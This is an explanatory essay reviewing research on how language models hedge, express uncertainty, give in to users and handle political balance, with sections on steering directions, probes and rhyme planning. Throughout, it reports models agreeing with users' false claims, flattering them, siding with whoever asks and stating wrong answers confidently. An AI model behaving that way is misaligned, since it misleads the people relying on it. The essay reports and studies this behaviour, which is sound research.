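In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined how closely a model's wording follows its uncertainty, which required a measure of each.

They measured the uncertainty in the wording, which they called verbal uncertainty, as one minus the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer. "Bournemouth" and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" make the same claim, but a listener would be less inclined to believe the second. If a listener gave the second answer a probability of 60%, its verbal uncertainty would be 0.4. In practice, a larger language model did the scoring.

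For the model's own uncertainty, they sampled several answers to the same question and measured how much the meanings varied. The measure is called semantic entropy. Suppose a model answers five times when asked how long a swollen gland in the neck usually lasts:

- "Two weeks."
- "About a fortnight."
- "Around 14 days."
- "A few days."
- "Two months."

The wording is different every time, but the first three answers mean the same thing. The five answers therefore form three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. To get the entropy, one multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

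entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

If all five answers had meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0. With five different meanings, it would be 1.61, the maximum for five answers.

The measure is misleading in two cases. A model that gives the same wrong answer five times scores 0, the same as a model that is certain and right. A model that answers "I don't know" five times also scores 0, even though those answers express as much doubt as possible.

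### A direction for sounding unsure

Ji and colleagues used three sets of trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They had each model answer under a prompt that encouraged it to express uncertainty, then picked out the questions whose answers sounded most doubtful and most confident. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question for each group. The direction is the doubtful average minus the confident one, as with persona vectors, scaled to a length of one.

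From the middle layers onwards, the directions from the three sets of questions were very similar. Adding the direction made the models' answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more confident. A direction from one set of questions had the same effect on the other two. The effect was weaker in Qwen, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its larger activations, since a vector of length one changes them proportionally less.

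The two groups contain different questions, unlike those used to find persona vectors, and the questions that get doubtful answers are probably more obscure. The direction may therefore represent something like the subject's unfamiliarity as well as a tendency to hedge. The steering results show that it controls the wording, but they don't rule this out.

Across the three sets of questions, the average correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.34 in Llama, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.28 in Mistral. A correlation of 0.34 means one measure accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. The correlation was much higher in the 70-billion-weight Llama, at 0.60, or 36% of the variation.

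Failing to account for "I don't know" answers probably makes the link look weaker than it is. The smaller Llama's correlation was only 0.05 on a set of questions where it declined to answer 43%, but 0.59 on a set where it declined 5%. Refusals can't fully explain the weak correlations, though, because Mistral's was just 0.24 on a set where it declined 6%.

There were also many wrong answers where the sampled meanings varied widely and the wording was confident. Before any steering, the models hardly ever hedged, and nearly always answered flatly or declined.

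### Steering against confident errors

If the wording doesn't reflect the doubt, steering might make it do so. Ji and colleagues first used both measures to predict which answers were likely to be wrong. For those questions only, they added the direction at a strength that depended on the mismatch:

strength = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, or 0 if this is negative

They put semantic uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1 and set an upper limit on the strength. With a semantic uncertainty of 0.8 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.1, the strength would be 0.7, and the method could add the missing hedge. With 0.3 and 0.5, the answer sounds more doubtful than it should, but the strength would be 0, so the method can't remove unnecessary hedges.

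The table gives the percentage of all questions in each category, averaged over the three sets, before and after steering.

| Model | Confident errors | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 32.4 → 22.3 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 46.9 → 29.1 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 48.1 → 34.6 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
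| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 29.7 → 23.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% in relative terms, and the models lost few correct answers. A model can avoid a confident error either by hedging the same wrong answer or by declining to answer. In the smaller Llama, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points. Of these, 6.7 came from fewer wrong answers of any kind, which mostly means more refusals, and 3.4 came from hedging. Mistral had a similar split. In Qwen, hedging accounted for 8.5 of the 13.5 points. The method's stated aim was nuanced wording, so it only partly succeeded in the smaller Llama and Mistral.

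On one set of questions, steering the smaller Llama in random directions reduced confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, and steering it in the verbal-uncertainty direction reduced them to 19.0%, so most of the improvement wasn't specific to that direction. On another set, random directions reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, and the verbal-uncertainty direction reduced them to 26.2%, which is much stronger evidence that the direction itself has an effect.

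Ji and colleagues also trained probes to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the activations at the end of the question. With these estimates, the method still reduced the smaller Llama's confident errors on all three sets, though by less than with the sampled answers. So before the model writes the first word of its answer, the activations already contain some information about how much its answers would vary. The probes might only detect that a question looks difficult, but even that would be a useful reason to hedge, and the unsteered model's wording reflected little of this information.

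These findings all concern trivia questions answered in about a sentence. In a long reply, one claim may need a hedge while the next doesn't, and adding the same direction to every token can't hedge only the claims that need it.

### Does "probably" differ from "might"?

A model's hedges could be informative even if they don't match what people mean by them. For example, a model might use "perhaps" whenever its answers are fairly stable and "possibly" whenever they vary a lot, and a reader who learned this pattern could tell from the word how stable an answer is.

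In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for such a code in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each sentence, they sampled further answers and had another model check how many contradicted it. If 3 of 10 did, the model's confidence in the sentence would be 0.7. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a particular hedge, and treated sentences with no hedge as another category.

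The averages transferred fairly well to new questions of the same kind, with a typical error between 0.08 and 0.16 depending on the model. On other kinds of questions, the error was between 0.12 and 0.29, so the same word goes with different levels of confidence in different subjects.

People do this too, so it isn't damning on its own. Studies that Ulmer and colleagues review found that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. On average, people use "possible" for a probability of about 42%, but they may use it for anything from 17% to 89%.

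More seriously, the models barely distinguished one hedge from another. Liu and Cohan measured this by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the hedges' confidence values divided by their mean. If a model had two hedges, one at 0.8 and one at 0.6, the coefficient would be 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 0.14. The models' actual coefficients ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, although confidence in individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1. Larger models used each hedge more consistently but distinguished between hedges even less.

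Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to another. But much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge, as the correlations for five of the models show.

| Model | Unhedged sentences included | Hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.78 |
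| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 0.88 | 0.27 |

With most of these models, readers can therefore learn something from whether a claim is hedged, but much less from whether the hedge is "probably" or "might". If the models behave this way with medical questions, the woman with the lump would be right to notice a hedge but not to read much into its wording.

Liu and Cohan gave four models a prompt saying the models were good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that such a prompt makes hedges match people's usage better, but in this study it made the hedges even harder to tell apart. Llama's coefficient fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

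Like semantic entropy, the test counts a model as confident when it is consistently wrong. It also instructs the models to hedge, which may have produced hedges they wouldn't otherwise use. Even so, this kind of calibration test could answer the practical part of the charge that a model merely imitates doubt. On this evidence, the hedges give some indication of the models' confidence, but one too coarse for a careful reader.

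### Why training may discourage hedges

Some evidence suggests that training on people's ratings discourages cautious prose. Ulmer and colleagues describe work by Zhou and colleagues (2024) on reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate replies. These models scored plain statements higher than statements with a phrase of strong confidence, and gave negative scores to statements that expressed doubt. Post-trained models rarely used phrases of confidence or doubt, and when they did, they used confident ones more often. This tendency toward confidence was weaker in models without post-training.

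Ulmer and colleagues also counted confident and doubtful phrases in four public collections of example conversations for post-training. Confident phrases outnumbered doubtful ones in three of the four, though many phrases could be read either way. So raters who prefer definite answers may have taught models to leave out hedges even when the activations contain some sign of doubt.

### Hesitancy as a style

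In essays, a model can sound thoughtful without weakening any particular claim. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes hedges that tie a claim to evidence or limit its strength from "performed hesitancy", which sounds like doubt but does neither. "Some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory" limits a claim, while "This is a deeply complex question" sounds careful without telling the reader what is doubtful or why.

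Bakhshi compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human essays predate ChatGPT. He gave the models questions based on the experts' topics and asked for about 1,500 words that took a clear position, acknowledged a counterargument and engaged honestly with uncertainty. A language model then labelled the rhetorical devices and hedges.

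| Measure | Experts | Other people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based hedges per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Three-part parallel phrases per essay | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |

The models used evidence-based hedges at a rate between the experts' and the other writers'. They performed hesitancy about once every nine sentences, compared with once every 17 or 18 for the two human groups. They left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 2.7% of the experts' and 8% of the other writers'.

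Bakhshi combined these counts in a score for rhetoric that outruns knowledge:

divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) ÷ (evidence-based hedges + 1)

All three quantities are rates per sentence. The score is high only if an essay has both elaborate rhetoric and performed hesitancy, and evidence-based hedges lower it. The average score was 0.009 for the experts, 0.012 for the other writers and 0.017 for the models. Other formulas were possible, and this one detects a style that may go with overclaiming. It does not measure whether a claim is true or how confident the model was.

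The comparison has two larger problems. A language model produced the labels, and Bakhshi did not check them thoroughly against human judgements. The instructions also asked the models to discuss uncertainty, and there is no reason to think the human writers were asked to do the same. Bakhshi thinks this request reduced the performed hesitancy, which would make the true difference larger. But it could just as easily have increased the hesitancy, since an essay that has to mention uncertainty may do so even if the writer has nothing definite to be uncertain about.

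Still, the finding helps explain how two common complaints can both be true: that assistants sound overconfident and that they never commit themselves. A reply can state a doubtful fact flatly and surround it with remarks about complexity. Ratings might encourage that combination if raters like a thoughtful tone but dislike hedging in the answer itself, though nobody has shown this.

### Hedges that have little to do with probability

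People also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt. In an example from Ulmer and colleagues, someone who is quite sure you misunderstood a paragraph may still say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" to soften the criticism. According to the linguistic studies they review, speakers hedge more towards people of higher status, such as a manager or a parent, and when the consequences are serious, as with a poor financial decision. Hedging also limits how far speakers can be held responsible for what they say. Confident speakers persuade people at first, but when they turn out to be wrong, they lose more trust than speakers who hedged.

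Listeners think a "possible" case of deafness is more likely than a "possible" case of insomnia, even when the two are equally common, perhaps because they suspect the speaker of breaking bad news gently. In a reply to the woman with the lump, "you might want to see a doctor" could be ambiguous in the same way. The "might" could express real doubt about whether she needs one, or it could just make the advice polite.

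Models also hedge differently depending on the social situation. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models while giving them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect trying to satisfy an interrogator. With no role, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it only in words or only as a number. In roles with a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms.

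The questions were the same for every role, so their difficulty can't explain the change. Calibration varied drastically between roles. For some combinations of model and role, confident phrases went with right answers and doubtful ones with wrong answers, while for others it was the reverse. A model's accuracy might vary somewhat with its role, but hedges that followed its accuracy would have stayed calibrated.

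This experiment measured only the models' output, and the internal studies described here don't distinguish hedges that express politeness from those that express doubt. Ji and colleagues had a judge score how doubtful an answer sounded, whatever the reason, and their trivia questions rarely call for tact. The direction they found might therefore soften a criticism as readily as it weakens a factual claim, such as the one about Bournemouth, or it might affect only factual claims.

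An experiment could distinguish polite hedging from hedging that expresses doubt by keeping a claim equally certain and changing only whether it is unwelcome. A model could tell one user that a stranger got a sum wrong, and tell another that they got it wrong themselves. The difference in activations would give a candidate direction for politeness. If this direction is separate from the one for doubt, adding it should produce more phrases like "you might have missed a digit" without changing how confidently the model answers trivia questions.

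## Balance and its failure: agreement, praise and even-handedness

Balance, unlike hedging a single claim, means giving each of several views the weight its reasons deserve, whatever the person asking hopes to hear. Suppose the woman with the lump had added, "I'm sure it's nothing, so I'll leave it. You agree, don't you?" A reply that then dropped the sentence about booking an appointment would fail her, because her wish to wait isn't evidence about the lump.

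Researchers have looked inside models for sycophancy, a failure of balance, much more than for balance itself. Sycophancy is easier to study because an experimenter can check, for example, whether a model accepts a user's wrong sum, whereas people rarely agree on how much space an answer should give each side.

### Agreeing, giving in and flattering

A model can use the same words, such as "Yes, that's right", to confirm a fact or to give in to a user's mistake. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activations differ between the two cases, and whether flattery shares a direction with either.

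The researchers used sums and simple facts that the model got right when the user expressed no view. The user then made a claim, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5". They counted a reply that repeated a wrong claim as sycophantic agreement, and one that repeated a correct claim as genuine agreement. They also added compliments such as "You are brilliant" to some replies, whether or not the claim was correct, and counted these as sycophantic praise. They computed a direction for each behaviour in much the same way as a persona vector.

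In Qwen3-30B, the directions for giving in to the user and for correctly agreeing were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Those layers distinguished agreement from disagreement, but did not distinguish the two kinds of agreement. The two directions were nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07), then became somewhat more alike after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both of them throughout.

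Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the model with one direction at a time. They added the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise. They subtracted the one for genuine agreement, because the unsteered model already agreed with nearly every correct claim. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in the targeted behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
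|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The direction for sycophantic agreement doesn't seem to simply represent false statements, although a reply that gives in to a user's mistake is also false. If it did, adding it should also have made the models reject users' correct claims, and that hardly happened. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the direction relates to honesty more broadly.

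The separation was less clean in realistic conversations. In a test where a user asks questions based on a false assumption over several turns, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made Qwen give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement direction. But the number of times it changed sides rose by similar amounts with the two directions (0.14 and 0.10).

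If the behaviours are separate, training a model to stop giving compliments may leave it just as likely to accept a user's mistakes. Suppressing agreement in general could also make it contradict users who are right. Vennemeyer and colleagues say a single persona vector for sycophancy still works because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture.

### Facts and opinions

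Many questions that call for balance have no correct answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) therefore compares giving in to the user on facts, where a model abandons a correct answer, with giving in on opinions, where it drops a neutral position and endorses the user's view as its own.

GPT-5-mini wrote the start of each conversation. The user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, the assistant corrected the claim or stayed neutral, and the user pushed back with one of ten stock phrases. The model under study then answered. GPT-5 labelled the answers, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample. The researchers trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on both. A probe scores 1 if it always ranks a sycophantic conversation above one that isn't, and 0.5 if it does no better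 than chance.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a probe for one kind of giving in, on opinions or on facts, also detected the other, but in Llama it did so much less well. The steering vectors for the two kinds were also similar in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) but not in Llama (−0.11). Baez and colleagues tried steering Llama with two separate vectors instead of a combined one. This cut the lowest rate of giving in they could reach without spoiling too many answers from 14% to 7% on opinions, but only from 11% to 9% on facts.

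So a model that resists pushback on arithmetic may still give in on politics, and the internal arrangement differs even between two fairly small models. Some of the difference could come from the conversations. The researchers matched their length, topics and pushback phrases, but acknowledge that the two sets probably still differ in other ways, which a probe could have detected.

### Where a stated opinion takes effect

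Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, traced the effect of a user's opinion through the layers of seven models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, each preceded by a sentence like "I believe the right answer is B" that named a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time.

To see when this happened, the researchers took the residual stream at each layer and computed logits from it as if the model had ended there. They then put each option on a scale from 0 to 1:

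score = (option's logit − lowest logit) ÷ (highest logit − lowest logit)

If the four logits at some layer were 4, 3, 1 and 0, the options would score 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear advantage. At about layers 16 to 19 of 32, the correct answer pulled ahead in runs without an opinion in the prompt, while the user's wrong answer pulled ahead in runs with one.

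When the prompt contained the opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead in the scores. The opinion seems to have stopped the model from reaching the answer it would otherwise have given. The word "overridden" in the paper's title suggests a slightly different process, in which the model first settles on the correct answer and then discards it.

Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between runs. Copying activations from a run without the opinion into one with it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last one, where the stream already holds the model's choice. A swap there would carry the answer over no matter which layers had produced it, so the experiment gives little evidence about layers 16 to 19. Swapping at those layers would have been a better test.

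The wording of the opinion mattered more than the user's credentials. Models gave in more to "I believe" than to "they believe", by 13.6% on average, while claims to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4% in any model. Fuentes and Mueller found a direction for expertise in a closely related Llama model, and steering along it changed how difficult the prose was, so Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that models don't represent the user's expertise. A model may represent expertise in a way that affects its vocabulary but not whether it agrees with the user.

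### No known mechanism for weighing two positions

These studies found directions for agreement and praise, and layers where a user's opinion starts to affect the answer, but none found a mechanism that weighs two positions against each other. Work on emotion adds directions for tone, including the "loving" vector that made Claude more sycophantic. A researcher could use such directions to predict that a reply will be sycophantic, but not to learn whether or how the model compares the reasons for waiting with the reasons for seeing a doctor.

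A model could write both sides of an argument competently without internally comparing their merits, since a "However" is usually enough to prompt a counterargument.

In these results, the closest thing to weighing is addition. On the exam questions, the model's knowledge and the user's opinion both affect the logits of the same four letters, and the model usually picks the letter with the highest total. That total includes every influence, even those that shouldn't count, such as whether the user wrote "I" or "they". To find a mechanism for weighing reasons, researchers would have to vary the strength of an argument while keeping its tone and source the same, then trace which components change the conclusion.

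### How ratings can reward agreement

Post-training can strengthen sycophancy even if nobody wants it. According to Wang and colleagues, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined the human ratings that developers use for training in 2023 and found a bias towards replies that agree with the user.

A small bias is enough. In a common form of this training, a reward model learns scores from pairs of replies that people have compared. If a share *P* of raters prefers reply A to reply B, the scores fit the ratings when

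score of A − score of B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Suppose 55% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user to an equally well-written one that corrects her. The gap between the two replies' scores is then ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. Training makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At the best trade-off between score and penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreeing rather than correcting by *e* to the power of the gap divided by the penalty's strength. If the strength is 0.1, that factor is *e*², or about 7.4. A model that had agreed half the time would then agree 88% of the time, although the raters were almost evenly split.

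The best-known case is GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model after widespread complaints that it uncritically echoed users' feelings.

Ratings can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues' seven models included OPT and Pythia, base models not trained on ratings, and even the least sycophantic of the seven chose the user's wrong option 46.6% of the time. A base model may do this simply because a letter that has just appeared in the text is likely to appear again. Post-training would then start from a model that already tends to repeat what the user proposes.

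Developers have since trained models towards the opposite behaviour. One approach uses invented conversations in which the right answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Another rewards replies that match a written description of a character. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits the company has used since early 2024, including answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". The company also puts instructions about political balance in the system prompt, text the model receives before every conversation in the Claude app.

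Another trait on Anthropic's list is that it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. That suits a question about abortion, but it could be harmful with a user who thinks that paintings predict disasters. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a definition of sycophancy that includes replies with no factual errors, if they affirm a user's beliefs or self-image at the expense of independent reasoning or appropriate correction. A model trained never to press a user could easily produce such replies.

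### Asking from both sides

Anthropic's test for political balance uses pairs of prompts with the same task and topic but opposing points of view, such as arguing for the Democrats' healthcare policy and arguing for the Republicans'. The November 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures. A pair counts as even-handed if both replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The grader also checks whether each reply acknowledges opposing views, for instance with "however" or "although", and whether the model refuses. According to the public code for the test, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader assigns a probability to each judgement, and a cut-off of 0.5 separates passes from fails. A score of 95% therefore means that 95% of the pairs passed, some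 perhaps narrowly.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Opposing views acknowledged | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. Grok and Llama acknowledged opposing views about equally often, but their even-handedness scores differed by 30 points, so the two measures capture different things. Two one-sided essays of equal quality count as even-handed, though neither is balanced on its own.

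Because Anthropic was grading its own models, it checked its grader against others. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. The disagreements were largest for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because the Claude models ran with their system prompt while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic found that system prompts can affect the results appreciably.

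Claude's scores have since risen. In April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 scored 95%, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*. In October 2026, Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the October run, according to its editorial *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

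The site tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 itself, using a judge model from another company, and they passed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That is consistent with a true rate of 99%, but even a perfect score on 36 pairs is consistent with a true rate of about 90%.

### The same quarrel, told differently

A model can treat both political sides alike and still be swayed by how a user tells a story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged each post by blaming the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict.

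Another model then reworded the posts without changing the conflict, and two reviewers confirmed this for a sample of 100. In another experiment, the researchers changed only how they asked for the verdict.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant detail, such as the weather, or one sentence removed | 7.5% |
| A cue about blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
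| Retold in the first person without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Same text, explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same text, instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Same text, no request for a verdict | 55.0% |

Irrelevant details made no real difference to the models' answers, which changed about 8% of the time even when the post was unchanged. Changing the point of view did affect their answers, even though who did what to whom stayed the same.

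The cues about blame didn't always work in the narrator's favour. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Across all the posts, this kind of self-justification increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, whereas a purely sycophantic model would have blamed the narrator less often.

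The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases under the standard instructions, but in only 9.2% when they received just the story, with no request for a verdict. They often offered support and practical advice instead. The 55% in the table is less certain than the other figures because a model had to infer these verdicts from free-form advice, and two people who labelled a sample agreed only 66.1% of the time. Still, the drop in blame is too large to dismiss, and a bare story is closer to what people type into a chat window. Some of the drop may be tact, since a person who describes a quarrel hasn't necessarily asked for a judgement. But *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* also cites work by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models, given each party's version of the same conflict, sided with whoever was asking in nearly half the cases.

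Verdicts were least stable in the cases where a reader most needs balance. Those that blamed everyone changed in 50.6% of cases, compared with 8.9% for those that blamed only the other party. Verdicts were also more likely to change when a post was reworded if the model had given varying answers to the original. The paper gives two different ranges for this correlation, 0.37 to 0.71 and 0.23 to 0.49, but it is positive in all four models.

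The models didn't hedge more when their verdicts were less stable, so a lack of hedging doesn't indicate that a verdict would stay the same if the story were retold. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this by subtracting the number of words of doubt, such as "perhaps", from the number of words of confidence, such as "clearly", in the explanations. The retellings that changed the most verdicts came with slightly more confident wording. In the third person, the balance shifted towards confidence by 0.082 words per 100, or about one word in every 1,200, which few readers would notice in a one-paragraph explanation.

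The written reasoning of some models was more informative. The researchers examined three models that show their reasoning before they answer, looking for passages that rechecked the facts or reconsidered the conclusion. The verdicts matched only 37.9% of the time when such passages appeared under all three ways of asking, compared with 76.2% when they appeared under none. These passages were therefore associated with doubtful cases, but they didn't make the verdicts more consistent.

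### Two sides whatever the evidence

A reply can contain two sides and still be unbalanced. If the woman wrote that her lump had been growing for two months, "some people would wait, while others would book an appointment" would be bad advice. A reply should change when the evidence changes, but not when only the user's hopes do. Paired prompts test whether a model treats opposing users alike, but not whether it gives each side the right weight. A model could therefore do well by giving every claim, however absurd, one paragraph for and one against.

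Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate on every topic, but to give several perspectives only where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". The company reports that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing political views substantially more often than Opus 4.7 did. Whether this is an improvement depends on which claims get the extra objections. The measure also doesn't distinguish serious objections from token ones.

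Being near the political centre is also not the same as being balanced. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a study of about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 questions in Swedish politics. Most of the models were usually near the middle of the Swedish parties. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The same texts might be far from the centre in another country, and the middle position on a question of fact may be wrong.

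A two-sided format can also hide a political preference. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports on a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. The researchers asked models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92%. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined the same request, and OpenAI objected that the test therefore doesn't reflect what most people experience.

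These percentages probably exaggerate the lean. If the software always took the most probable token, a model that gave one party's candidate a 55% probability in every race would name that party every time. But the study also found differences in what the models searched for before they answered. ChatGPT more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok on immigration, taxes and crime.

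That difference may matter more than the forced choices. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a sample of 250,000 conversations with Claude. Only about 0.01% of US users' conversations included a request for advice on how to vote, and questions such as where a candidate stands on an issue were more common. If other chat systems have similar users, a model that gives both candidates equal space could still favour one of them by its choice of issues.

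## What is prepared before the words appear

Suppose the reply about the lump contained the sentence "Waiting is reasonable, but a lump that is still there after two weeks needs a doctor." The first half is a concession that the woman may be right to wait, and the second half limits it. A person who writes this usually has the limit in mind from the start. A model might too, or it might arrive at the same text by writing "Waiting is reasonable" with nothing further prepared, picking "but" as a likely next word, and only then producing something to follow it.

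To tell the two apart, researchers have to look for the second half in the residual streams while the model is still writing the first. The emotion study of Claude found that part of a reply's tone is already detectable at the colon before it, but a tone is less specific than a point. Most research on how models prepare particular words uses rhyme, because the end of one line restricts how the next can end.

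### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model can produce a rhyming line. It can improvise, writing one token at a time and selecting a rhyme only at the last position, or it can plan, selecting a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance and then choosing the words before it to fit. The paper counts the process as planning only if a representation of the future word is active early and influences every token that leads up to that word.

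In Haiku, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. So the model had prepared the ending several words ahead, and changing it also changed the words in between.

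### Rhymes in other models

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, an early representation helps cause the model to write the goal word. In backward planning, the words in between make the goal word more likely. A careful concession needs both. For example, "Waiting is reasonable" leaves room for a limit later in the sentence, while "Waiting is the right decision" would make that limit sound like a contradiction. A model can choose the first wording for that reason only if it already represents the limit.

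The paper reports evidence of planning for both rhymes and answers to questions in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less evidence of planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, steering with a feature for a different rhyme sound changed the rhyme, so they did plan forward.

To test for backward planning, the researchers steered a model toward a new rhyme, kept the words it wrote before the rhyme, and had the unsteered model finish the line. If those words had prepared for the new rhyme, the unsteered model should often have used it. Instead, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The paper concludes that Qwen-3 models plan couplets forward but not backward. It also notes that the figure is inflated because the test used only couplets the models had rhymed successfully.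 The first line also still set up the original rhyme, which could have outweighed a small contribution from the words in between.

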